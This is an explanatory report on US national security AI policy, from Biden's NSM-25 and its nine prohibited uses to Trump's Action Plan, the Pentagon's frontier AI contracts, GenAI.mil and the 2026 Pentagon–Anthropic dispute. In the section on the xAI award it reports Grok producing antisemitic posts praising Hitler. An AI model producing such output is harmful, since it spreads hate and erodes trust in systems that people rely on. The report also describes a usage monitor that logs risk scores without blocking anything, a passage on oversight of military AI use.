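# US national security AI policy from Biden's October 2024 memorandum to Trump's June 2026 replacement

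## Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its rules on use

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the first US presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. Alongside it the White House published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the Framework), which set out what military, intelligence and other security agencies could and could not do with AI. Under President Donald Trump, the Pentagon made much greater use of commercial AI in military work, and in early 2026 it clashed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who sets the limits on use. On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-25 and signed a replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Several of the Biden rules that sound strictest forbid very little, so their exact wording matters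 when judging how much of his policy survived.

### Why national security systems had separate rules

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch, issued without a vote in Congress. The president cites powers under the Constitution and existing statutes, then instructs departments. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, a Trump order on cybersecurity, follows the same form under a slightly different name. Because such an order rests on the powers of the office, the next president can cancel it with a signature. Citizens also cannot go to court to enforce one. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) includes the usual clause saying it creates no right enforceable against the government.

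NSM-25 dealt mainly with AI in national security systems. Federal statute defines these as information systems that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. The statute does not count routine payroll and personnel software as mission-critical. The definition also covers systems that handle classified information.

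Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) separated national security AI from other government AI. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to write AI rules for federal agencies, but it excluded national security systems from those rules and called for a separate memorandum to cover AI in them. OMB director Shalanda Young's (2024) memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, better known as M-24-10, required safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety and exempted national security systems.

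People who commented on the draft of M-24-10 warned that an agency could escape the rules by attaching a trivial security purpose to a policing or immigration tool. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the executive order did not allow it to cover national security systems, and that federal law limits the grounds on which an agency can classify a system as one. Both points are correct, but each agency still classifies its own systems.

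### What Biden ordered

NSM-25 had three objectives: the United States was to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, its agencies were to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and its diplomats were to build international rules for the technology. Private companies, rather than the government, were leading the development of AI, as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2024), stressed in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* on the day the memorandum was released. Most of its detailed orders follow from that fact, because the government had to help those companies grow, guard their secrets, test their products and learn to buy them.

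Biden declared the lawful entry of highly skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal authority to attract them. He also told the White House chief of staff's office to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and for the power plants, transmission lines and fiber links that support it. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned their own computing facilities.

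The memorandum gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities so that intelligence agencies would get better at spotting foreign threats to the AI industry. It gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. Biden singled out model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned in training, because anyone who steals them can avoid most of the cost of building the model.

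The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became AI companies' main point of contact for testing. It had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models (general-purpose models near the best available performance) before their release. The tests were to measure whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models with those abilities. All of this was voluntary for companies. Agencies with the relevant classified knowledge handled classified testing, with the National Security Agency (NSA) covering offensive cyber threats and the Energy Department covering nuclear and radiological ones. The Energy Department was to finish its initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of getting access to it. Under the Framework, each agency still decided whether to use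 a model for a particular mission.

The memorandum also sought to speed up AI procurement and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to form a working group and 210 days to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules. Sullivan wanted agencies to field the most advanced systems soon after developers finished them. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, in expert reactions Just Security collected that week, thought the emphasis on frontier models was misplaced because many of the most transformative military uses of AI to date had little to do with them. A more immediate problem was that most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office, as the American Institute of Physics noted.

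### The nine prohibited uses

The Framework applied to any AI that was part of a national security system, whether an agency had built it or bought it. It first banned any use of AI that violated domestic or international law, then listed nine specific prohibitions.

| Agencies could not use AI to | Qualification in the wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights | "based solely on" that exercise | Close to existing law; a second reason takes the case outside the ban |
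| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Bars what was already unlawful |
| Disadvantage people by race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits | "unlawfully" | Bars what was already unlawful |
| Detect or infer a person's emotional state | except for a "lawful and justified reason" | New limit with an open-ended exception |
| Infer religion, race, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data | "relying solely on" biometrics | New but narrow limit |
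| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | Bars untested or unsupervised use |
| Decide a person's immigration status or entry | the "final determination" | New limit; AI may still do the preparatory work |
| Circulate intelligence analysis that rests solely on AI output | without sufficient warning to readers | A labeling rule |
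| Take the human out of decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | New as a rule on AI for every security agency |

The introductory words further limit the list to AI that an agency uses "with the intent or purpose to" do these things. A system that chills speech as a side effect might break the law, but the list's ban on suppressing speech would not cover it.

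Four of the prohibitions went beyond existing law: those on emotion detection, on inferring traits from biometrics, on final immigration decisions and on nuclear weapons. The ban on emotion detection was stricter than the civilian rules, since Young had let civilian agencies use such systems if they followed the safeguards. But its exception was wide, because the text gave only one example, the health of consenting government staff, and did not limit agencies to similar reasons. The immigration rule left the final decision to a human, but the Framework separately listed "determining an individual's immigration classification" among the risky uses it permitted, so an officer could presumably have approved a recommendation produced entirely by AI. The nuclear rule repeated a commitment the Pentagon had already made in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

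On the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), an official told reporters that the prohibitions would be "not surprising", and they were modest compared with what campaigners had wanted. In a July 2024 letter on the Brennan Center's website (2024), civil society groups had asked the administration to ban or heavily restrict mass surveillance, the selection of targets for strikes, and emotion recognition, among other uses. The Framework included the qualified ban on emotion recognition but no ban on mass surveillance. It left AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's standing policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

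### High-impact AI and its safeguards

Much more government AI was likely to fall into the Framework's middle category. High-impact AI was AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against that definition, and certain uses counted as high-impact by presumption:

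- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, where that could affect their liberty, job or immigration status
- determining immigration status
- work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon
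- malicious software that rewrites itself or spreads without human oversight
- finished intelligence analysis that AI alone produces
- the uses that M-24-10 listed as affecting rights or safety, when they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration

Agencies had to follow a dozen minimum practices for each such use, starting within 180 days (by late April 2025), including for systems already in service. An agency first had to assess in writing the AI's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, with evidence that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It was not supposed to use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train operators in the system's limits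 and the danger of trusting it too much. After deployment, it had to monitor the system regularly and conduct periodic human reviews.

A Chief AI Officer in each agency ran the process. The officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. This was allowed if the practice would itself increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to give reasons in writing and report the waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not waive the nine prohibitions. This oversight role was in tension with the officer's duty to promote AI inside the agency and remove barriers to its use.

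Each agency also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses. Under M-24-10, most civilian agencies had to post a version of their inventories online. For national security systems, the Framework guaranteed the public only an annual count of waivers, oversight reports with the classified parts removed, and lists of any categories that a department had added to the prohibited or high-impact uses.

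### An insider-threat tool under the rules

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a commercial model to read its employees' network activity and flag possible insider threats, meaning staff who might leak or sell secrets. The tool runs on a classified network, and a flag can lead to dismissal. The agency first has to settle which rules apply, because M-24-10 might apply instead of the memorandum's rules if the tool ran on an ordinary personnel system.

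None of the prohibitions bans the tool outright. If the model flagged people solely because they had attended a protest, the agency would break the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights. That ban would probably not apply if the model flagged them for attending a protest and downloading files at midnight. A feature that inferred anger or stress from employees' messages would fall under the ban on emotion detection unless the agency had a "lawful and justified reason". The agency itself would decide whether catching spies qualified, so it might well allow the feature.

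The tool is clearly high-impact. The Framework's list names insider threats, and the list it imports from M-24-10 adds workplace surveillance and decisions to fire. Calling the flag only a lead for human investigators would do little to change that, because the listed activity is classifying someone "to inform" decisions about their employment.

So the agency would have to assess and test the tool before using it, and the testing rule matters most here. If ten of 10,000 employees are threats, a model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will produce nine correct flags and about 100 false ones. Realistic testing should reveal this, and training should teach investigators that a flagged colleague is probably innocent. But the Framework set no maximum error rate, so the agency could decide that catching nine threats was worth 100 needless investigations and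 use the tool anyway. It would also have to get a description of the training data from the vendor, check whether the model made more mistakes about some demographic groups than others, and make a named person or office accountable for the consequences.

Further safeguards apply because the tool affects federal staff. The agency must tell employees when AI informed their dismissal or loss of access to classified information, "as consistent with applicable law", and must offer human review of a disputed decision "where practicable". The wording appears to let the Chief AI Officer waive the notice on the ground that it would tip off a real spy. The public would then see that waiver only as part of the annual total. An employee dismissed in error could not sue under the Framework and would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

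### Self-policing, delay and the drafters' answers

The agency in this example writes the assessment, arranges the tests, weighs the results and grants itself any waiver. This was civil liberties groups' main complaint. On the day of release, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that security agencies would be allowed to "police themselves", as Newsday reported. The Center for Democracy and Technology made the same point, according to *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024).

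Under the Framework, every official required to approve or review a high-impact use worked for the agency or the White House. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, observed in Just Security that agencies had to report to the president or the national security adviser but never to Congress. She wanted the National Security Council to lead a review of high-impact operations, and she wanted waivers to be hard to get. In the same collection, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center doubted that internal watchdogs would be enough, because those at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop racial and religious profiling. She added that outsiders could not tell which programs came under the Framework and which under M-24-10.

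Patrick Toomey, the ACLU's national security deputy director, wrote that the memorandum was silent on notice and redress for individuals. This was overstated, because the Framework provided both for federal employees, with the qualifications already described. He was right about everyone else. For example, a traveler placed on a watchlist with the help of an AI system could expect no notice and no route of appeal under these rules.

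Other critics feared that the rules would slow the government down. In *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Brandon Pugh wrote that China and other competitors would not respect American guardrails. Pugh did not object to responsible use, but worried that officials were fixing categories of forbidden and restricted use while the technology was changing quickly and nobody could yet judge its advantages. Pugh feared that a useful application might stay off limits because officials had not foreseen it, and therefore wanted the lists reviewed continuously.

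In reply, Sullivan said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and compared the rules to early railroad safety standards, which had let trains run faster. An official on the White House call said that agencies experiment less and adopt less where law and policy are unclear. That is plausible, since an officer who does not know whether a tool is permitted has good reason not to use it. But it is an argument for clear rules, and phrases such as "lawful and justified reason" and "as appropriate" leave that officer unsure what is allowed. Sullivan also promised regular updates, which the drafters had made easy by letting a committee of deputies at the National Security Council amend the Framework without a new presidential order.

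Officials on the call had less to offer on self-policing. When a reporter asked about the high error rates of commercial AI tools, they pointed to internal checks: the accreditation that every national security system goes through, pilot projects, and a group of government lawyers working on new legal questions. Some of the lawyers' work was also secret. Charlie Savage of the New York Times later reported on a previously confidential directive that told military and spy agencies how to handle Americans' personal information when using AI. The best defense of the drafters came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former Biden White House official. He was skeptical about the exceptions but noted in Just Security that the documents went well beyond what was strictly required in protecting people.

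Congress had not written those protections into law. Deeks had argued that it should, and Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and backed the memorandum, wanted the administration to work with Congress on a clearer strategy, according to Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024). Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a Pentagon job overseeing AI policy, told Roll Call that implementation would be "absolutely critical" whoever won the presidential election. Trump won the election twelve days after Biden signed the memorandum.

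## The first year under Trump: the AI Action Plan and the frontier AI contracts

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that had called for NSM-25, but left the memorandum in place. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and told them to immediately review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The review covered NSM-25 because Biden's order had required the memorandum, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* explained.

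The Council thought Trump might keep most of NSM-25, which shared his aim of American leadership, and cut its reporting requirements, or he might repeal Biden's AI policies altogether. He did neither for more than sixteen months. A 2025 Just Security podcast listed NSM-25 among the Biden policies still in place "so far", and it formally remained in place until June 2026, when the White House dismissed it as outdated and announced its replacement in a *Fact Sheet* (2026).

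Biden's memorandum formally remained in force, but agencies may not have been following it. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) pointed out that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum long before he publishes a decision. It is not publicly known whether Trump did so.

### What became of NSM-25's deadlines

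Trump took office 88 days into NSM-25's timetable. Shaw counted more than 80 tasks that the memorandum required of agencies. Most of those with deadlines came due under the new administration, and the outcomes varied considerably.

The AI Safety Institute met its April 2025 deadline for testing frontier models months early. By the end of 2024, it and its British counterpart had published results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But Anthropic had released the Claude model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so part of this work would have happened anyway.

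Trump kept Biden's aim of building AI infrastructure faster but changed the method. Biden had followed NSM-25 with a January 2025 order that offered federal land for data centers. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued his own, which sped up permits and dropped Biden's emphasis on clean power. He also pursued purchasing reform by a different method, ordering a rewrite of the entire federal purchasing rulebook in April 2025. The recommendations on buying AI were due on 22 May 2025, but there is no public sign of them.

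Biden had made skilled immigration a national security priority, but Trump restricted it. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, with exceptions in the national interest. University laboratories and small startups often can't pay that much to hire a star researcher, though large companies can.

The public record doesn't show whether officials completed the intelligence tasks. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after the inauguration, and Shaw expected Biden's staff to finish it before they left. The study of weak points in the AI supply chain was due in April. Both would probably have produced classified documents, so the lack of a published result is only weak evidence that officials didn't do the work.

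The most important deadline was 22 April 2025, when the Framework's safeguards for high-impact AI took effect. Here too, outsiders can't tell whether agencies tested their systems as required, waived the requirement or ignored it, because no agency appears to have published the promised count of waivers and the inventories of high-impact uses were not public. Critics had complained in 2024 that agencies would police themselves. After the change of administration, even the national security adviser, who was supposed to receive the agencies' reports, worked for a president who had ordered a review of the whole policy.

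### M-25-21 and the high-impact category

Trump replaced Biden's rules for AI in ordinary federal systems sooner than those for national security. On 3 April 2025 his budget director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21 to replace Biden's M-24-10. Both memos exempted national security systems.

Vought kept more of the earlier approach than Trump's language about Biden's AI policy suggests. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. Vought merged them into one, "high-impact AI", the term Biden's staff had used in the Framework. AI counted as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covered effects on civil liberties, access to jobs and public services, health, critical infrastructure and certain strategic assets.

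For such uses, agencies still had to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, keep human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and consult users or the public. They had a year to comply, and Chief AI Officers could still grant waivers. Vought dropped the requirements to assess the effect on equity and to let people opt out where practicable. He also dropped the requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, so a person could have a right to appeal a decision without learning that AI had contributed to it.

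One commentator on the Just Security podcast read Vought's memos mainly as "a continued spur" to agencies to find good uses for AI. That reading seems right, and the surviving safeguards are consistent with it, because Vought, like Sullivan, presented public trust as a condition for faster adoption.

Replacing M-24-10, the civilian memo, also affected NSM-25, because the Framework had borrowed part of its high-impact list from that memo. Shaw had foreseen that a repeal would undercut the borrowed part. The change did not affect uses listed in the Framework itself. But it was now unclear whether the Framework still covered tools that it had included only through M-24-10's list, such as one that forecast crime inside the United States.

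### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Trump's January order did not mention the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

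CAISI still kept most of the job that NSM-25 had given the institute. It remained the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI's testers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. Lutnick also gave CAISI the tasks of examining foreign models for hidden weaknesses or malign influence and opposing foreign regulation that burdens American companies. Later that September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. The voluntary testing program is probably the part of NSM-25 with the best public evidence of survival.

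### The Action Plan's defense provisions

The plan Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. Its section on the Pentagon called for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" while keeping its use secure and reliable, and made five recommendations. A later chapter on infrastructure added a sixth, on data centers.

| Subject | Recommendation in the Action Plan | Counterpart in NSM-25 |
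|---|---|---|
| Talent | Identify the AI skills that Pentagon staff need and set up programs to develop them | Close: agencies had to find training opportunities and revise their hiring policies |
| Testing grounds | Set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, starting with a study of its requirements | No shared facility; the Framework required each agency to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions |
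| Automation | List the workflows to automate first, and switch permanently to AI once automation succeeds | None; NSM-25 promoted adoption without a program to replace existing workflows |
| Computing in an emergency | Sign agreements with cloud companies that give the military priority access in a national emergency | None; NSM-25 dealt with the government's own computing facilities |
| Military colleges | Turn the Senior Military Colleges into centers of AI research and teaching | None by name; part of the general duty to train staff |
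| Secure data centers | Write standards for data centers that can resist the most capable state attackers, and expand classified computing | Partial: agencies had to plan facilities for large-scale AI and help protect model weights |

The Senior Military Colleges are six schools with cadet corps, including the Citadel and Norwich University, that are separate from service academies like West Point. They supply many officers, so AI skills taught there would eventually reach units across the armed forces.

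The Action Plan's recommendation on automation departs furthest from Biden's approach. If a military office wanted to use AI to sort incoming intelligence reports, and the output counted as high-impact, the Framework required the office to show in writing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and then to keep checking the system. The Action Plan recommended that the office switch permanently to AI "as quickly as practicable" once automation had succeeded. An office could do both, but the Action Plan didn't define success, and an office that had dismantled its old procedure would struggle to go back if the AI later performed badly.

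The AI Action Plan also addressed reliability. It told the Pentagon to keep refining its guidance on responsible and generative AI, told the intelligence agencies to publish a standard for AI assurance, and backed research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. But it had no equivalent to the nine prohibited uses, and it set almost no deadlines, whereas NSM-25 had given officials a date for most tasks. Having so few deadlines gave agencies more flexibility in carrying out the plan, but made it much harder to say that an agency had failed.

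### Four contracts worth up to $200 million each

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began buying frontier AI before the plan came out. On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched a government business and announced a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

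All four awards were prototype other transaction agreements, which the military uses to pay for experimental technology without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for federal contracts, according to a newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2025). These agreements are faster to negotiate and suit companies with little experience in government contracting, which was one of Biden's goals for purchasing reform. They are also harder to track, because they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database, as the journalist Jack Poulson reported.

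The Pentagon legally committed just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the $800 million that the press reported. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), each July recipient got a commitment of $1,999,998. The notice lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, evidently xAI's contracting entity. An earlier Department of War notice gives the same figure for OpenAI. The rest of the $800 million depended on options that the Pentagon was free not to exercise, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

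When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted its one-year schedule with big technology contracts that have huge potential values but little guaranteed money. Later data make that contrast look weaker. HigherGov, a service that compiles federal contract records, still showed about $2 million obligated to OpenAI when the record last changed in March 2026. The end date had moved to June 2027, and the listed potential value had grown by one dollar. The record covers only one agreement, and the Pentagon could also buy the companies' models through other contractors. Even so, $200 million is not a reliable figure for what the Pentagon paid any of the companies under these awards.

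The official purpose was for each company to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning military operations and office work. The CDAO was particularly interested in agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. The CDAO did not specify the missions, but Doug Matty, who headed the office, spoke of using commercial products in combat-related tasks, intelligence and business systems.

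At least two of the four companies publicly tied their Pentagon work to limits they had written themselves. Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as a reason that Claude suited sensitive work. It planned to build prototypes adapted to Pentagon data and to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to comply with company policies that banned developing or using weapons. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) presented Google's award as a way to speed up the Pentagon's AI and cloud capabilities. xAI offered custom models for national security and expected to make its models available on classified networks soon.

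NBC News reported that planning for the contracts began under the Biden administration, and the Council on Foreign Relations described frontier AI pilot projects as something NSM-25 had required of security agencies. The Pentagon had also finished an 18-month study of generative AI in December 2024 and cautiously endorsed the technology. The contracts are therefore a part of Biden's policy that survived. The Trump administration signed them and expanded their use, but it inherited the idea of bringing in several leading AI companies at once.

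### Objections to the xAI award

xAI was a late addition. Glenn Parham, a technical lead for generative AI at the CDAO who left in March 2025, told NBC News that nobody in the planning had discussed the company before then and that its award "kind of came out of nowhere". In the days before the July announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok had also produced a string of antisemitic posts, in which it praised Hitler.

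Musk's position added to the suspicion, because he had spent months helping the administration cancel federal contracts (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Grok was unreliable and poorly safeguarded, that Musk had had access to sensitive contracting data while in government, and that nothing showed the contract would stop him from exploiting data on competitors (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”*). She asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether officials had discussed the deal with Musk, what xAI would do under the contract, and who would be accountable for any failure caused by Grok.

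Her concern about reliability was stronger, because the Hitler episode was public and recent, and a model that behaves erratically on a social network may do so elsewhere. The evidence of favoritism was circumstantial. Parham left four months before the award, and the office could have added a bidder for ordinary reasons in that time. xAI was also building models to compete with the other three companies, and a buyer that wants to avoid depending on one supplier has good reason to include a fourth. Still, the public can learn little from this kind of agreement about how the Pentagon chose its suppliers, so the suspicion was hard to dispel.

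### GenAI.mil and the evidence of use

The broadest adoption came through GenAI.mil, which Hegseth announced on 9 December 2025. The website gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reported that the site began with Google's Gemini and that staff could use it for tasks such as research and writing documents. The Pentagon cleared the site for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

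The site passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. A Pentagon official put the number at 1.2 million in April 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026), and by June it was 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, and Fortune (2026) put the total at 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about 3 million.

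The most useful figure is for regular use. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, estimated that about 500,000 people, roughly one in six Pentagon staff, used the service nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Mazol said only about 80,000 had been using generative AI when Trump returned to office. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) reported a higher number than Mazol's total of 1.7 million. The two totals conflict unless the two officials were counting different things, and Mazol's is safer to use.

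Staff had also created some 100,000 AI agents on the site by April. Neither number measures whether the work improved, and a person who drafts one email a day counts as one user, the same as a person who has automated an entire procurement process. Users had mixed reactions to the service at first, according to DefenseScoop. Much of this use would have been outside the high-impact category under either Biden's or Trump's rules, because drafting a memo is rarely the basis for a decision about someone's rights or safety.

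More consequential uses were on classified networks. Anthropic had already made Claude available there through Palantir, a data analytics company whose software many military and intelligence units use. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article, the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence under the $200 million pilot. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the technology was in use during the war with Iran. AI use also spread through Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders find targets and plan operations. Harper reported in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel used it.

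Mazol also wanted frontier models on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks and in its most restricted programs. His colleague Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more worried about computing power. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said, and suggested choosing models that fit each task instead of using the largest for everything.

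## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits from the vendor. Anthropic refused to give up two limits. Less than eight weeks after the order, Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings on his decision.

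### The January strategy

The order was part of a new AI strategy, one of three memoranda that the Pentagon issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy's premise was that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that slowed AI delivery, unless a statute imposed it. Read literally, this power covered the safeguards in Biden's Framework, because Congress had never enacted them, but a Pentagon board could hardly overrule a presidential memorandum that was still in force.

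The contract language appeared in a passage on "Responsible AI" that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". It barred models with ideological "tuning" that made their answers less truthful, as Defense One (2026) reported. Hegseth also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave acquisition officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add the new term, according to the text quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. He also told the CDAO to revise the Pentagon's existing AI guidance to match.

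The new term referred only to law, and the Framework was policy. An office that used a model in a way that broke one of Biden's nine prohibitions but no statute would have disobeyed the president but presumably still complied with its vendor contract.

### Anthropic's two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let defense users analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some intelligence collection. It kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

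The disagreement began in fall 2025 during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

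Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported. On that account, Anthropic's limits would not have blocked anything the military wanted to do. But the Pentagon's demand conflicts with Anthropic's terms wherever the law permits something the terms forbid. For example, an intelligence office might buy location records for millions of Americans from a commercial broker and have Claude assemble them into individual profiles. If government lawyers approve the project, a contract for any lawful use allows it, while Anthropic's terms would probably forbid it. The same conflict exists for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for them without banning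 them, and a defense secretary can rewrite it.

On both subjects Anthropic's terms were stricter than Biden's Framework, which had banned neither use.

The limits were also hard to enforce because they were purely contractual and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The Pentagon's version had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or an official disclosure.

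### From ultimatum to removal order

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the Pentagon needed a supplier it would label a danger under the first.

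Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

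Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks.

Michael described Claude as a "black box" controlled by a company that had grown hostile. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation, that it had sought an approval role in operational decisions, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their existing terms allowed. The last complaint concerned the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports in the court record summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply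 Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The complaint about an approval role was based on a December meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

On the morning of 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

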